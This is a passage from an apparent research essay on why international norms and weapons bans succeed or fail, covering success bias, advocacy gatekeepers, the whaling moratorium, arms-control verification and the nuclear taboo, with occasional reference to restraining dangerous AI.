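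This bias makes norms in general look rarer and weaker than they are, so it partly offsets success bias. It is less clear whether it also leads people to underrate campaigners, because many taken-for-granted rules may have grown out of habit, imitation or conquest. Suppose researchers had overlooked another fifty successful norms, only ten of which had skilled entrepreneurs. Norms would then succeed nearly twice as often as the original figures implied, but the share of successes with skilled entrepreneurs would fall from 80% to 50%. If skilled entrepreneurs had been behind nearly all of the overlooked norms, that share would rise instead. Nobody has good evidence on which case is closer to the truth.

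### Looking where nothing happened

Some researchers have found ways to include failures. They studied local protest and agreements between American states, so the success rates they found do not apply to international norms, but their methods might.

Doug McAdam had long criticised the study of social movements for relying on famous ones. For *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), he and Hilary Boudet chose twenty American communities where a company or agency had proposed a large energy project that federal regulators thought posed significant environmental risks. Existing theories predicted opposition in these communities, and McAdam and Boudet chose them without regard to whether any had arisen.

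McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one of the twenty communities produced a real movement, which was short-lived and tame. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests. Nobody was arrested or injured. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. Studies of famous movements would have led a reader to expect far more opposition.

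The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, an article on twenty at-risk communities of the same kind, reports movements in ten of them. The rates, one in twenty and one in two, presumably differ because the researchers set different thresholds, and anyone who compares success rates for norms will have the same difficulty. McAdam also concludes that objective threats are a poor predictor of movements. The study shows that a threat is not enough to start a movement, but it can't show how much a threat adds, because it has no communities without one for comparison. Collier and Mahoney warn that a lack of variation in a supposed cause is as limiting as a lack of variation in the outcome.

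In an older experiment, the researchers avoided the problem of finding the failures by creating the grievance themselves. McAdam describes how William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina recruited 33 groups, telling them the research was about community standards. During each session, the person in charge pressed the group harder and harder to make statements that would help an oil company in a legal case against a petrol station owner. By the end, the participants could see that the company was using them. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. Because the researchers had put all 33 groups in the same situation, they knew how many had a reason to resist and did not.

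The most direct test of success bias comes from research on how policies spread among the American states. Scholars in this field worry about "pro-innovation bias", the habit of studying only policies that many states adopted. One review covered studies of 23 policies, and on average just over 29 of the fifty states had adopted each. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) instead examined interstate compacts, formal agreements between states, and included all 43 that were open to the whole country. All fifty states had joined a compact on juveniles, but only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska had joined one on failed insurance companies, and five compacts had a single member each.

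Karch and colleagues ran the same statistical analysis on all 43 compacts and on just the 19 successes, which at least twenty states had joined. The influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large among the successes as in the full set, and the effect of a compact's complexity looked more than four times as large. However, the number of states that had already joined had almost twice as much effect in the full set as among the successes. The involvement of professional associations and interest groups, such as the Council of State Governments, made states significantly more likely to join in the full set but made no observable difference among the successes.

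These organisations are the study's closest equivalent to norm entrepreneurs, and looking only at successes made their influence seem smaller than it was. Studying only successes can also produce the opposite error, which is the one norm research is accused of, depending on the method used. Collier and Mahoney use a hypothetical example to show that, in a statistical analysis, keeping only the cases with high scores on the outcome cuts a cause's estimated effect from 0.77 to 0.18. If most widely adopted compacts had organisations behind them, a statistical comparison among those compacts would have included few that lacked one. A historian who read the files of the same compacts would have found an organisation in nearly every one and might well have given it the credit. Geddes noticed the same problem with labour repression. Looking at the same five countries, a careless statistician would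 conclude that repression had no effect on growth, while a careless historian would conclude that it caused growth.

Most norm research consists of case studies, so it is more likely to overstate than understate what campaigners can do. But the result for compacts is a reason not to assume that campaigners will turn out to matter less once researchers count the failures. Compacts are also easier to identify than norms because each has a written text and a list of members. Even so, an idea for a compact that nobody drafted would not be among the 43.

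## Why do many causes never become international norms?

Many causes fail before any government has to take a position on them, because people who want a new norm usually have to win over other campaigners first. Charli Carpenter calls this step agenda vetting. In her account, a few central organisations, such as Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the World Health Organization (WHO), act as gatekeepers. Smaller organisations tend to follow when these gatekeepers take up a cause, and a cause the gatekeepers turn down seldom gets much further.

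### How gatekeepers choose

Carpenter, Sirin Duygulu, Alexander Montgomery and Anna Rapp studied these choices in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (*International Organization*, 2014). They surveyed people who work on human security, a field concerned with threats to people rather than to states. They analysed organisations' websites to find out which issues the network worked on and which organisations were at its centre. Then they asked about forty practitioners in focus groups why some problems get attention and others don't.

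The practitioners gave five kinds of reason: the qualities of the campaigner, the qualities of the organisation that might adopt the cause, the political climate, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they discussed particular causes, they cited the last two much more consistently. Relations within the network include who else works on a problem, who vouches for the campaigner, and whether the new cause would interfere with an existing one. Carpenter and her colleagues think these relations also affect how good a cause looks, because a problem seems more serious when a respected colleague is already working on it.

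Practitioners may not know or admit why they turn causes down. An official would probably rather tell a researcher that a cause fell outside the organisation's mandate than that donors would dislike it.

Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) follows three campaigns, which she summarised on Duck of Minerva. All three had committed norm entrepreneurs, so having one can't explain why some got further than others.

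The campaign against infant male circumcision was the least successful. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Carpenter thinks a cause is more attractive to gatekeepers if it has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and some emotional appeal. It should also differ from the network's existing work, but not too much. Circumcision had vulnerable victims, but the perpetrators were their parents. Amnesty International found the cause difficult to adopt without medical proof of harm, and WHO and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting male circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV. The cause also had to compete with the campaign against female genital mutilation, a practice most people considered much graver. Carpenter attributes the failure largely to the network and to how the campaigners presented their case, but a sceptic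 could reasonably reply that the gatekeepers had looked at the merits and were not convinced.

The second campaign called for armies to compensate civilians they harm in lawful operations. The idea came from Marla Ruzicka, an American aid worker, and her organisation, CIVIC, carried on the work after she died in Baghdad in 2005. The victims were sympathetic, but nobody had broken the law, which presumably made the cause awkward for organisations that work by exposing violations. CIVIC made some progress with the armies themselves. In 2010, NATO members agreed on non-binding guidelines for payments to civilians in Afghanistan.

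The third campaign, against autonomous weapons, is the best evidence that gatekeepers matter. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues had little success until Human Rights Watch backed a ban in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, according to World Politics Review, and thirty sent people to a conference in London the following April. Governments were soon discussing the weapons at the United Nations. The endorsement probably explains the sudden support, since the merits of a ban can hardly have changed in a month.

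Human Rights Watch may have joined because the cause already looked promising, though, since drone strikes had made robotic warfare a public issue by 2012. In that case, some of the growth would have come anyway. But Carpenter points out that campaigners passed over drones, which the public already cared about, in favour of a weapon that did not yet exist. They also passed over depleted uranium ammunition, which critics blame for harming the health of thousands of people. Public concern was evidently neither necessary nor enough for campaigners to take up a cause.

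Researchers still think gatekeepers have a great deal of power. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, review two decades of work on the subject and report that rich Western organisations continue to dominate the international women's movement. There are exceptions, such as Bolivia, where organised working children persuaded policymakers to lower the effective minimum age of employment, in defiance of international treaty standards. It is unclear how much online campaigning helps a cause that needs a treaty. Some organisations now let members start their own petitions, which may offer a way around the gatekeepers, but the new digital organisations mostly pressure national politicians and do not seek access to international bodies.

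### Rebels in search of sponsors

Clifford Bob had reached a similar conclusion in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), a study of why some insurgent and protest movements win foreign backing when others with equally serious grievances do not. Bob compares the situation to a market in which many movements compete for a few sponsors. A movement has to make itself known abroad and then present its grievances so that they match a sponsor's existing work.

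One of his main cases is the Ogoni, a small people in the oil-producing Niger Delta. Their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, approached Western organisations in the early 1990s without success. By his own account, Greenpeace told him that it did not work in Africa, and Amnesty International asked whether anyone was dead or in jail. The Ogoni had mainly demanded political autonomy and a share of the oil revenue, but after they put more emphasis on Shell's pollution of their land, environmental groups became interested. Human rights groups followed when the Nigerian military cracked down. Other minorities in the delta had similar complaints but attracted less support.

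Bob also compares two Mexican insurgencies. The Zapatistas, who rose up in 1994, gained admirers around the world, while the Popular Revolutionary Army, which appeared two years later and also claimed to fight for the poor, gained hardly any. These comparisons include the failures that most early norm research left out. The cases are not perfectly matched, however, because the Zapatistas soon stopped fighting and began negotiating, and a foreign organisation could have preferred them for that reason alone.

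Foreign backing also does not guarantee success. Nigeria's military government hanged Saro-Wiwa in 1995 despite worldwide protests. A movement can also win sponsors for its own struggle without creating a norm. Bob's findings are therefore better evidence about how organisations choose which movements to support than about how norms arise.

### The bomb without a photograph

Cluster munitions took a different route from the one Carpenter describes. Sweden and several other governments proposed banning them in the 1970s, so they reached negotiations without a large campaign. As Elvira Rosert's comparison showed, the 1980 convention restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions.

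Rosert attributes the difference to salience, the attention an issue gets. Americans had protested for years against Dow Chemical, which made napalm, and newspapers around the world had printed the 1972 photograph of a burned Vietnamese girl running down a road. There was no such photograph for cluster bombs, so governments that wanted to keep them could refuse a ban without much embarrassment.

Cluster munitions then received little attention for most of two decades. Unexploded bomblets lie in fields and kill people much as landmines do, but the campaigners who won the 1997 landmine treaty largely left them out of it. Human Rights Watch took up the issue after NATO used cluster bombs in Kosovo in 1999, and formed a coalition with other organisations in 2003. Israel's bombardment of southern Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets, and Norway then started the negotiations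 that produced the 2008 treaty. In *Norm emergence as agenda diffusion* (2019), Rosert treats norm emergence as the spread of an issue from one agenda to another. In the 1970s, cluster munitions were on the diplomats' agenda but not yet on the campaigners'.

Doctors and diplomats knew in the 1970s what cluster munitions did to people, so the merits of a ban do not fully explain why it took three decades. They may explain part of the delay, because each new war added to the evidence about unexploded bomblets.

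### The advantages of saying no

When a cause does reach governments, it meets defenders of the existing rules, whom Bloomfield calls norm antipreneurs. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* explains why they usually have the easier job. Campaigners have to show both that the present arrangement is a problem and that the proposed norm would solve it, while defenders need to win only one of those arguments. Bloomfield takes from Legro the point that most people prefer the status quo unless it fails catastrophically. Even then, the old idea tends to survive if no credible alternative has support. A new norm is unproven by definition, so its opponents can always call it naive.

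International institutions add to this advantage because states designed them to protect sovereignty. Many need consensus or a large majority to change anything, any of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. A new norm grows stronger as precedents accumulate, so opponents can keep it weak by preventing its application.

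Bloomfield's examples come mostly from the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries should act, by force as a last resort, when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. World leaders endorsed it in 2005. In 2007, a UN mission to Darfur used its language in a report that was very critical of Sudan. Sudan rallied Arab and Asian governments to block discussion of the report, and a different group then wrote one that did not mention the principle. The UN Secretary-General also asked that year for a special adviser on the subject and more staff, but opponents on the budget committee held up the money until 2010.

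Bloomfield places the roles in a dispute over a norm on a spectrum from pure entrepreneur to pure antipreneur, and some resisters fall between the two. The competitor entrepreneur agrees that something must change but proposes a different rule. Brazil played this role in 2011, when it suggested limits on how countries use force to protect civilians. The creative resister gives up a little to keep most of the existing order. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted "moral" investments while financial regulation changed only slightly. It is unclear whether they were sincere or making a tactical concession, and campaigners could easily mistake such firms for converts.

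Nearly every proposed norm has a status quo to overcome, so the advantages of defenders help explain why failure is common. On their own, they do not explain why the landmine ban succeeded and global labour standards did not. Bloomfield argues that the outcome depends on how entrenched the old norm is and on whether a crisis or a shift in power gives campaigners an opening. In his later work on conservative networks, Bob doubts that defenders and campaigners differ much, since both build coalitions and smear their opponents. Bloomfield replies that Bob studied gun control and sexuality, on which there were few international rules to defend.

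Governments can also stop a cause by weakening the people who would promote it. Hall and colleagues report that more than 130 countries have increasingly repressed non-governmental organisations over the past three decades, mostly by non-violent means such as restricting their funding. India barred 14,500 organisations from receiving foreign money between 2014 and 2019.

### Whaling, where the campaigners won the vote

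Campaigners against commercial whaling overcame this kind of resistance without persuading their opponents. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to conserve whales for the whaling industry. From the 1960s, environmental activists attacked whaling as immoral and unsustainable, and won over former whaling countries such as the United States and Australia. Changing the catch limits required three-quarters of the votes, so the campaign's allies recruited new members, which helped raise the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982. That year the commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial quotas at zero from 1986.

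Bailey's *Arrested Development* (2008) nevertheless treats the campaign as a failure. It uses Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle to ask why the new norm had not become institutionalized, and gives five reasons. The norm was ambiguous, no community of experts formed to support it, and it clashed with other powerful norms. The leading anti-whaling states also lost prestige relative to the whaling states. Finally, the activists' tactics failed to win over the public in the main whaling countries and provoked a backlash. Many Norwegians came to see Greenpeace as a rich foreign bully with no respect for their way of life.

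Hurd (2012), in *Almost Saving Whales*, judged the same moratorium a success by most measures. According to official statistics, whalers killed some 66,000 whales in 1961 and 386 in 1989. The number had risen to about 2,000 by 2008, partly because members could opt out of the ban, as Norway did, or issue permits for scientific research, as Japan did. That was still 97% fewer than in 1961.

The moratorium was only one cause of this decline. Whalers had destroyed the stocks they depended on, the commission had begun to cut quotas in the 1970s, and industrial chemistry had replaced whale oil in most of its uses. Hurd and Bailey disagree mainly about what counts as success. The campaign did very well if success means fewer whales killed, but Bailey's verdict is closer to the truth if it means that people in Norway, Japan and Iceland came to think whaling was wrong.

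A failed compromise in 2010 shows how much the ban on commercial whaling itself had come to matter. Negotiators proposed giving the whaling countries legal quotas, which might have cut the annual kill from about 2,000 whales to under 1,000. Anti-whaling groups fought the plan because it would have made commercial whaling legal again. They preferred a ban that some countries evaded to legal quotas under which fewer whales might have died. Their preference has some logic, because governments can raise a legal quota later.

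Banning whaling took a three-quarters majority, and lifting the ban would take the same. Bloomfield estimated that the pro-whaling side, with about half of the 89 members, needed about 45 recruits to overturn the ban, but that would give it only two-thirds of the votes. It would need about 89, which is most of the countries that have never joined.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The remaining members met in Hobart, Tasmania, in September and October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean states, proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, so the moratorium on commercial whaling stayed in force in its fortieth year, Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026)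 reports. The anti-whaling side also failed to get a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. That proposal, under discussion since the 1990s, again fell short of the necessary majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026). Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, a background article for the campaign group Pro Wildlife, counts three countries that still hunt whales despite the ban.

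Whaling may end in some of these countries because too few people buy whale meat. In a 2021 poll of 1,037 Norwegians, only 2% said they often ate it, down from 4% two years earlier, and nobody under 35 did (*Norwegian attitudes on whaling*, 2021, from the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling). But people who never eat whale can still resent foreigners who want to forbid it.

### Telling the explanations apart

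These studies offer four explanations for why a cause fails: it was weak on the merits, it lacked allies in the advocacy network, opponents blocked it, or it would have required powerful states to give up too much. These explanations partly concern different stages. A cause without allies may never reach a government that could block it, whereas the effort to restrict cluster munitions reached governments and failed there.

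Merit is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers who call two causes equally deserving are relying on their own judgement. A fairer test would have outsiders score a long list of causes by how many people each problem harms and how badly, without knowing which causes succeeded. If the scores predicted success poorly, merit could not be the main explanation. The cases so far suggest it isn't, since autonomous weapons and cluster munitions both went from neglect to prominence without a comparable change in the arguments against them.

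The influence of gatekeepers is also hard to separate from that of states. An organisation may turn a cause down because it expects governments to refuse a ban, and a researcher would then attribute to the network a failure caused by state interests. The focus groups provide some evidence against this, because practitioners mentioned the political climate less consistently than relations within the network. Internal memos from the time would be better evidence, but they may be scarce. Hall and colleagues warn that activists are reluctant to discuss disagreements with their partners and that some deliberately leave no trace of their ties. They also warn that the standard directory of international organisations tends to miss small and short-lived groups, whose causes are the most likely to have failed.

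State interest explains a good deal about why some countries turned against whaling, but less about why others carried on. By the time the United States and Australia turned against whaling, they had little left to lose by giving it up. Hurd notes that the countries that carried on all subsidised their whaling, so they were not protecting a valuable industry either. Peez and Zimmermann's *Contestation and norm change in whale and elephant conservation* compares the whaling moratorium with the ban on international trade in ivory, which also dates from the 1980s. Governments partly relaxed the ivory ban in 1997 and 2000 but kept the whaling moratorium. The wildlife trade treaty requires a two-thirds majority for such changes, while the whaling commission requires three-quarters. The voting rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because an evenly divided whaling commission would not reach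 two-thirds either.

Opposition from great powers does not always defeat a cause. The United States, Russia and China opposed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and both treaties went ahead without them. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that their opposition even helped, because smaller states saw a chance to lead and campaigners praised them for it. But most of the countries that joined early had less at stake than the three that refused. To find out how much a gatekeeper's support helps against determined states, researchers would need to study causes that Human Rights Watch or the Red Cross backed strongly and that a critical state had good reason to reject.

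## What do weapons bans look like when the failed ones are counted?

Norms against weapons are harder to sustain than norms against whaling, because a government that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war. Legro's *Which norms matter?* compares three kinds of warfare that governments condemned between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and the use of chemical weapons. In the Second World War, governments abandoned restraint in submarine warfare almost at once and in bombing after some months. They refrained from using chemical weapons throughout the war, except for Japan, which used them in China.

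Kowert and Legro had complained that scholars judged a norm's strength by its results, so Legro measured strength separately from them. He asked how clearly the rules defined what they forbade (specificity), how long they had lasted and how they had stood up to violations (durability), and how widely governments accepted them (concordance).

The submarine rule was the strongest. The London Protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. All the major naval powers accepted it, including Germany and Japan. When unidentified submarines attacked shipping during the Spanish Civil War, nine governments agreed at Nyon in 1937 to hunt them down.

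The norm against gas ranked second. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was simple, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had faced little penalty for using mustard gas in Ethiopia. The norm against bombing was the weakest. The Hague Regulations forbade attacks on undefended towns, but governments could not agree on how that applied to aircraft, and rules for air warfare drafted in 1923 never became a treaty.

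If stronger norms restrain states better, the submarine rule should have held best and the bombing rule worst. Only one of the three comparisons fits that prediction, because the norm against gas outlasted the norm against bombing, but the submarine rule, the strongest of the three, broke down first.

Legro's alternative explanation was organisational culture, meaning what a military service believes about how to fight and win. A service plans and trains for the kind of war it believes in, and advises its government accordingly. Germany's submarine arm had prepared to attack merchant shipping and pressed for permission to do so. The Royal Navy saw submarines as minor support for the battle fleet, and kept to the rules until the spring of 1940. The Royal Air Force had based its case for being a separate service on bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force trained mainly to support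 the army. This account predicts that Britain would be the first to break the restraint on bombing. In Legro's reading it was, because it attacked the industrial Ruhr in May 1940, months before Germany set out to bomb British cities. Armies on both sides disliked gas, which interfered with the campaigns they wanted to fight. Legro found that organisational culture matched what countries did in nearly every case, while the strength of the norm matched much less often.

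The claim that Britain went first holds only for the air war between Britain and Germany, since Germany had bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam the day before Britain approved the Ruhr raids. American submarine warfare fits neither explanation well. The US Navy had trained its submarines mostly to support the battle fleet, and the United States had accepted the London Protocol, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. It is also somewhat circular to predict that a navy will attack merchant ships because it has spent years preparing to.

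*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a survey by two American defence analysts, gives other reasons for the same pattern. They think Hitler at first spared British cities because he feared that Britain would reply in kind. They also find that a complete ban usually works better than a rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances. "No gas" is easy to understand and to check. The submarine rule was precise, but it required a submarine to surface, stop a ship and look after its crew, which submarines could not do safely in wartime. Such a rule would score high on Legro's measure of specificity, but a better measure would also account for whether forces could follow the rule and still fight.

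### Gas, and who could answer with it

Richard Price gave the norm against chemical weapons more credit than Legro did. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price traces it to the Hague Declaration of 1899, in which governments renounced shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had used them in battle. Germany evaded the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and both sides then used gas on a huge scale. Price argues that the norm survived because diplomats had already put gas in its own category, so any use counted as a breach. Armies that expected others to condemn gas had less reason to build their plans around it.

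If Price is right, Legro's two explanations are largely compatible, because the armies' dislike of gas, which Legro treats as organisational culture, may have come partly from the norm. It may also have come from having fought in gas masks, which restrict a soldier's sight and breathing and make it harder to aim.

The belligerents' conduct suggests that fear of retaliation mattered most. Italy used gas against Ethiopians and Japan used it against Chinese troops, neither of whom could retaliate in kind. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, never used it against a power that could retaliate. In July 1944, Churchill told his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and to leave morality out of it. They advised against such attacks on practical grounds.

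The best evidence for the taboo comes from the Pacific. By 1945, Japan had little capacity to retaliate with gas against American forces and almost none against American cities, and thousands of Americans were dying on Iwo Jima and Okinawa. The United States still did not use gas. Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use it first, and that promise, or the opinion behind it, seems to have had some influence. This suggests that the norm contributed to restraint in the only one of Legro's three cases where restraint held, but that other factors contributed a great deal too.

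### Forty-four restraints

Three norms in one war are a small sample. Scharre and Lamberth include a table of 44 historical attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. Grouping their verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
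|---|---|---|
| Successful, in full or with exceptions | 25 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons, weapons on the moon |
| Partly successful, or overtaken by technology | 4 | Incendiary weapons (1980), missile exports |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Limits on navies (1922–36), intermediate-range missiles (1987) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows (1097 and 1139), rules for submarines, landmines (1980) |
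| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Leaving out the three unknown cases, 25 of 41 attempts (61%) succeeded and only six (15%) failed outright. These results are much more encouraging than you would expect from the warnings about success bias.

But the list is itself selective, because nearly every row is a restraint that a ruler or a group of states actually adopted. Just one row concerns a treaty that states signed or discussed but never ratified. The list includes the successful 2008 effort to restrict cluster munitions but not the failed attempt in 1980. Scharre and Lamberth describe the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference, where 31 nations tried and failed to limit the size of their armies, and the fruitless negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact over conventional forces through the 1970s and 1980s. Their table omits the conference and includes only the treaty that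 finally came out of the negotiations. Nobody knows how many failures are missing, but if there were one omitted failure for every attempt with a known outcome, the success rate would drop from 61% to 30%.

Some successes also appear more than once. The treaties that made Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa nuclear-free zones count towards both the row on nuclear tests and a row of their own. The Outer Space Treaty accounts for two rows. Several of the successes required the parties to give up very little. For example, few military leaders in 1967 had immediate plans for the moon.

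Whether a weapons restriction counts as a success also depends heavily on when it is judged. The table lists limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success, but the last treaty imposing them expired in February 2026, and several European states have left the landmine treaty. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s held for 14 years and rank as short-lived, while Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns rank as a success because they lasted about 250 years.

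The table is more useful for comparing successes with failures than for estimating odds. Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions for success into two groups. The first affects whether states want a restraint, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with how useful it is. Usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical ones, but governments find them far more useful and have not given them up. The second affects whether a restraint can work, which depends on whether the line is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it, whether states can detect violations, and how many states have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated treaties partly because only two states had to agree.

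Clarity has the most visible support in the table. The submarine rules and the 1980 rules on landmines and incendiary weapons regulated how states could use a weapon without banning it. Two of these three sets of rules failed and the third had mixed results. The landmine rules told armies to mark and record their minefields, but by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, mostly unmarked. Campaigners then sought a complete ban. Even that ban, like the one on cluster munitions, has exceptions in its definitions. Australia kept an artillery shell that scatters two anti-tank submunitions because the cluster munitions treaty's definition excludes it. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters wanted the stigmatizing power of an absolute rule and put the compromises in the definitions.

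Legal force makes little difference to whether states comply. States have broken binding treaties, especially in wartime, and kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which limits exports that could help in making chemical or biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth claim that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. But elsewhere they allow that an internal sense of what is appropriate can also restrain them. The United States did not use gas in the Pacific, which is a good reason to prefer the milder claim.

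Scharre and Lamberth warn that although governments find it easier to renounce a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, they are bad at predicting how it will develop. Early bans therefore work better when they target a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows ones that dazzle them temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rule of "no AI" could be as clear as "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is.

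### Treaties that nobody could check

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that arms control is exceedingly rare. This is puzzling, because two rivals that both limit their weapons can keep the same balance of power and save money. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements are rare because each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but not so much that the knowledge gives it an advantage in war.

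In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches for it. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, λ is the chance that one round of effort produces them, and k is what the effort costs. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the total the deal saves the two states, which is the most the cheating state can lose, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ is slightly below one because future gains and losses count for less.

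If λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 50, and we ignore discounting, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the deal works if spies and satellites would catch at least one attempt in three. If G is only 30, one in nine is enough. In Coe and Vaynman's example, limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons would therefore take less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating on a total ban changes the balance of power more.

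When spies and satellites are not enough, states need inspectors, who may also learn other secrets. Iraq in the 1990s had abandoned its banned weapons programmes but would not fully prove it. The office that hid the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have helped his enemies. The two countries never reached a deal, and the United States invaded in 2003.

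The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and people living near the shipyards could see the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military use, and only close inspection would have detected the change. Britain opposed such inspection in the early 1930s partly because it would have shown France how weak the British forces were. In principle, the great powers could have avoided most of the need for inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the cost to their economies would have been enormous.

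The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the problem in 1987, when they agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles. The United States had initially proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. The final treaty restricted access much more. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

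Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings, Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, because they differ in period, weapons and the kinds of states involved. In the interwar and Cold War settings they compare agreements with failures to agree, as the critics of norm research recommend. They do not give a success rate for negotiations. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which is a measure of how much was at stake.

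Coe and Vaynman's claim that arms control is rare is compatible with Scharre and Lamberth's success rate of 61%. Coe and Vaynman consider all the occasions on which rivals could have adopted a restraint, while Scharre and Lamberth mostly count restraints that states did adopt. Scharre and Lamberth also call arms control the exception.

The model does not include shame, but shame could lower G. A government that thought a weapon disgraceful, or feared that others would think so, would gain less from having it, and the parties could then manage with weaker monitoring. Stigmatization might therefore help a treaty when compliance can almost be verified, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to replace monitoring altogether where cheating would win a war.

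### One taboo, unbroken so far

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is naturally the most attractive precedent for people who want to stigmatize dangerous AI, since it concerns an enormously powerful weapon and involves all the major powers. It is also a single case with a single outcome so far, and eighty-one years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk had been a constant 3.6% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no nuclear use in that time. At that rate, the next use would more likely than not come within twenty years. The record alone cannot rule out a fairly high risk, and it certainly can't show that a taboo kept the risk down.

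In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examines what American leaders said when they considered using nuclear weapons, from Hiroshima through the wars in Korea and Vietnam to the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the best evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They were speaking in private and had no reason to exaggerate a constraint they wanted to remove. In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald finds that American leaders hardly gave serious thought to using their own.

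Deterrence could also explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. It fits relations between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but other cases less well. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, yet it used no nuclear weapons in war after bombing Japan. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, although Argentina had none. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed supporters, so deterrence may help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons there.

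Nuclear weapons may also have been less useful than they looked. Four scientists who studied their possible use in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that they would bring no decisive advantage and could invite attacks on crowded American bases. Colin Powell, the senior American officer in the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff work out how many small nuclear weapons it would take to destroy an Iraqi division in the desert, and that the number was unnerving. An officer who is already repelled by the idea of using nuclear weapons may be more willing to believe that they would not work, so the moral and military reasons are difficult to separate.

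In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul prefers the word "tradition" because he thinks "taboo" is too strong for something that governments plan to break in an emergency. He argues that leaders hold back largely because using the bomb would set a dangerous precedent and provoke moral revulsion that would ruin their country's reputation. Restraint of this kind could give way if a leader's position became desperate enough, whereas a leader who thought using the bomb unthinkable wouldn't weigh the consequences at all.

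Tannenwald's evidence makes it hard to believe that norms had no effect, but it shows much less about how large the effect was. Deterrence, doubts about military value and moral aversion all favored restraint for most of the period, and a leader who felt all three would have held back even without one of them.

### Asking the public about Mashhad

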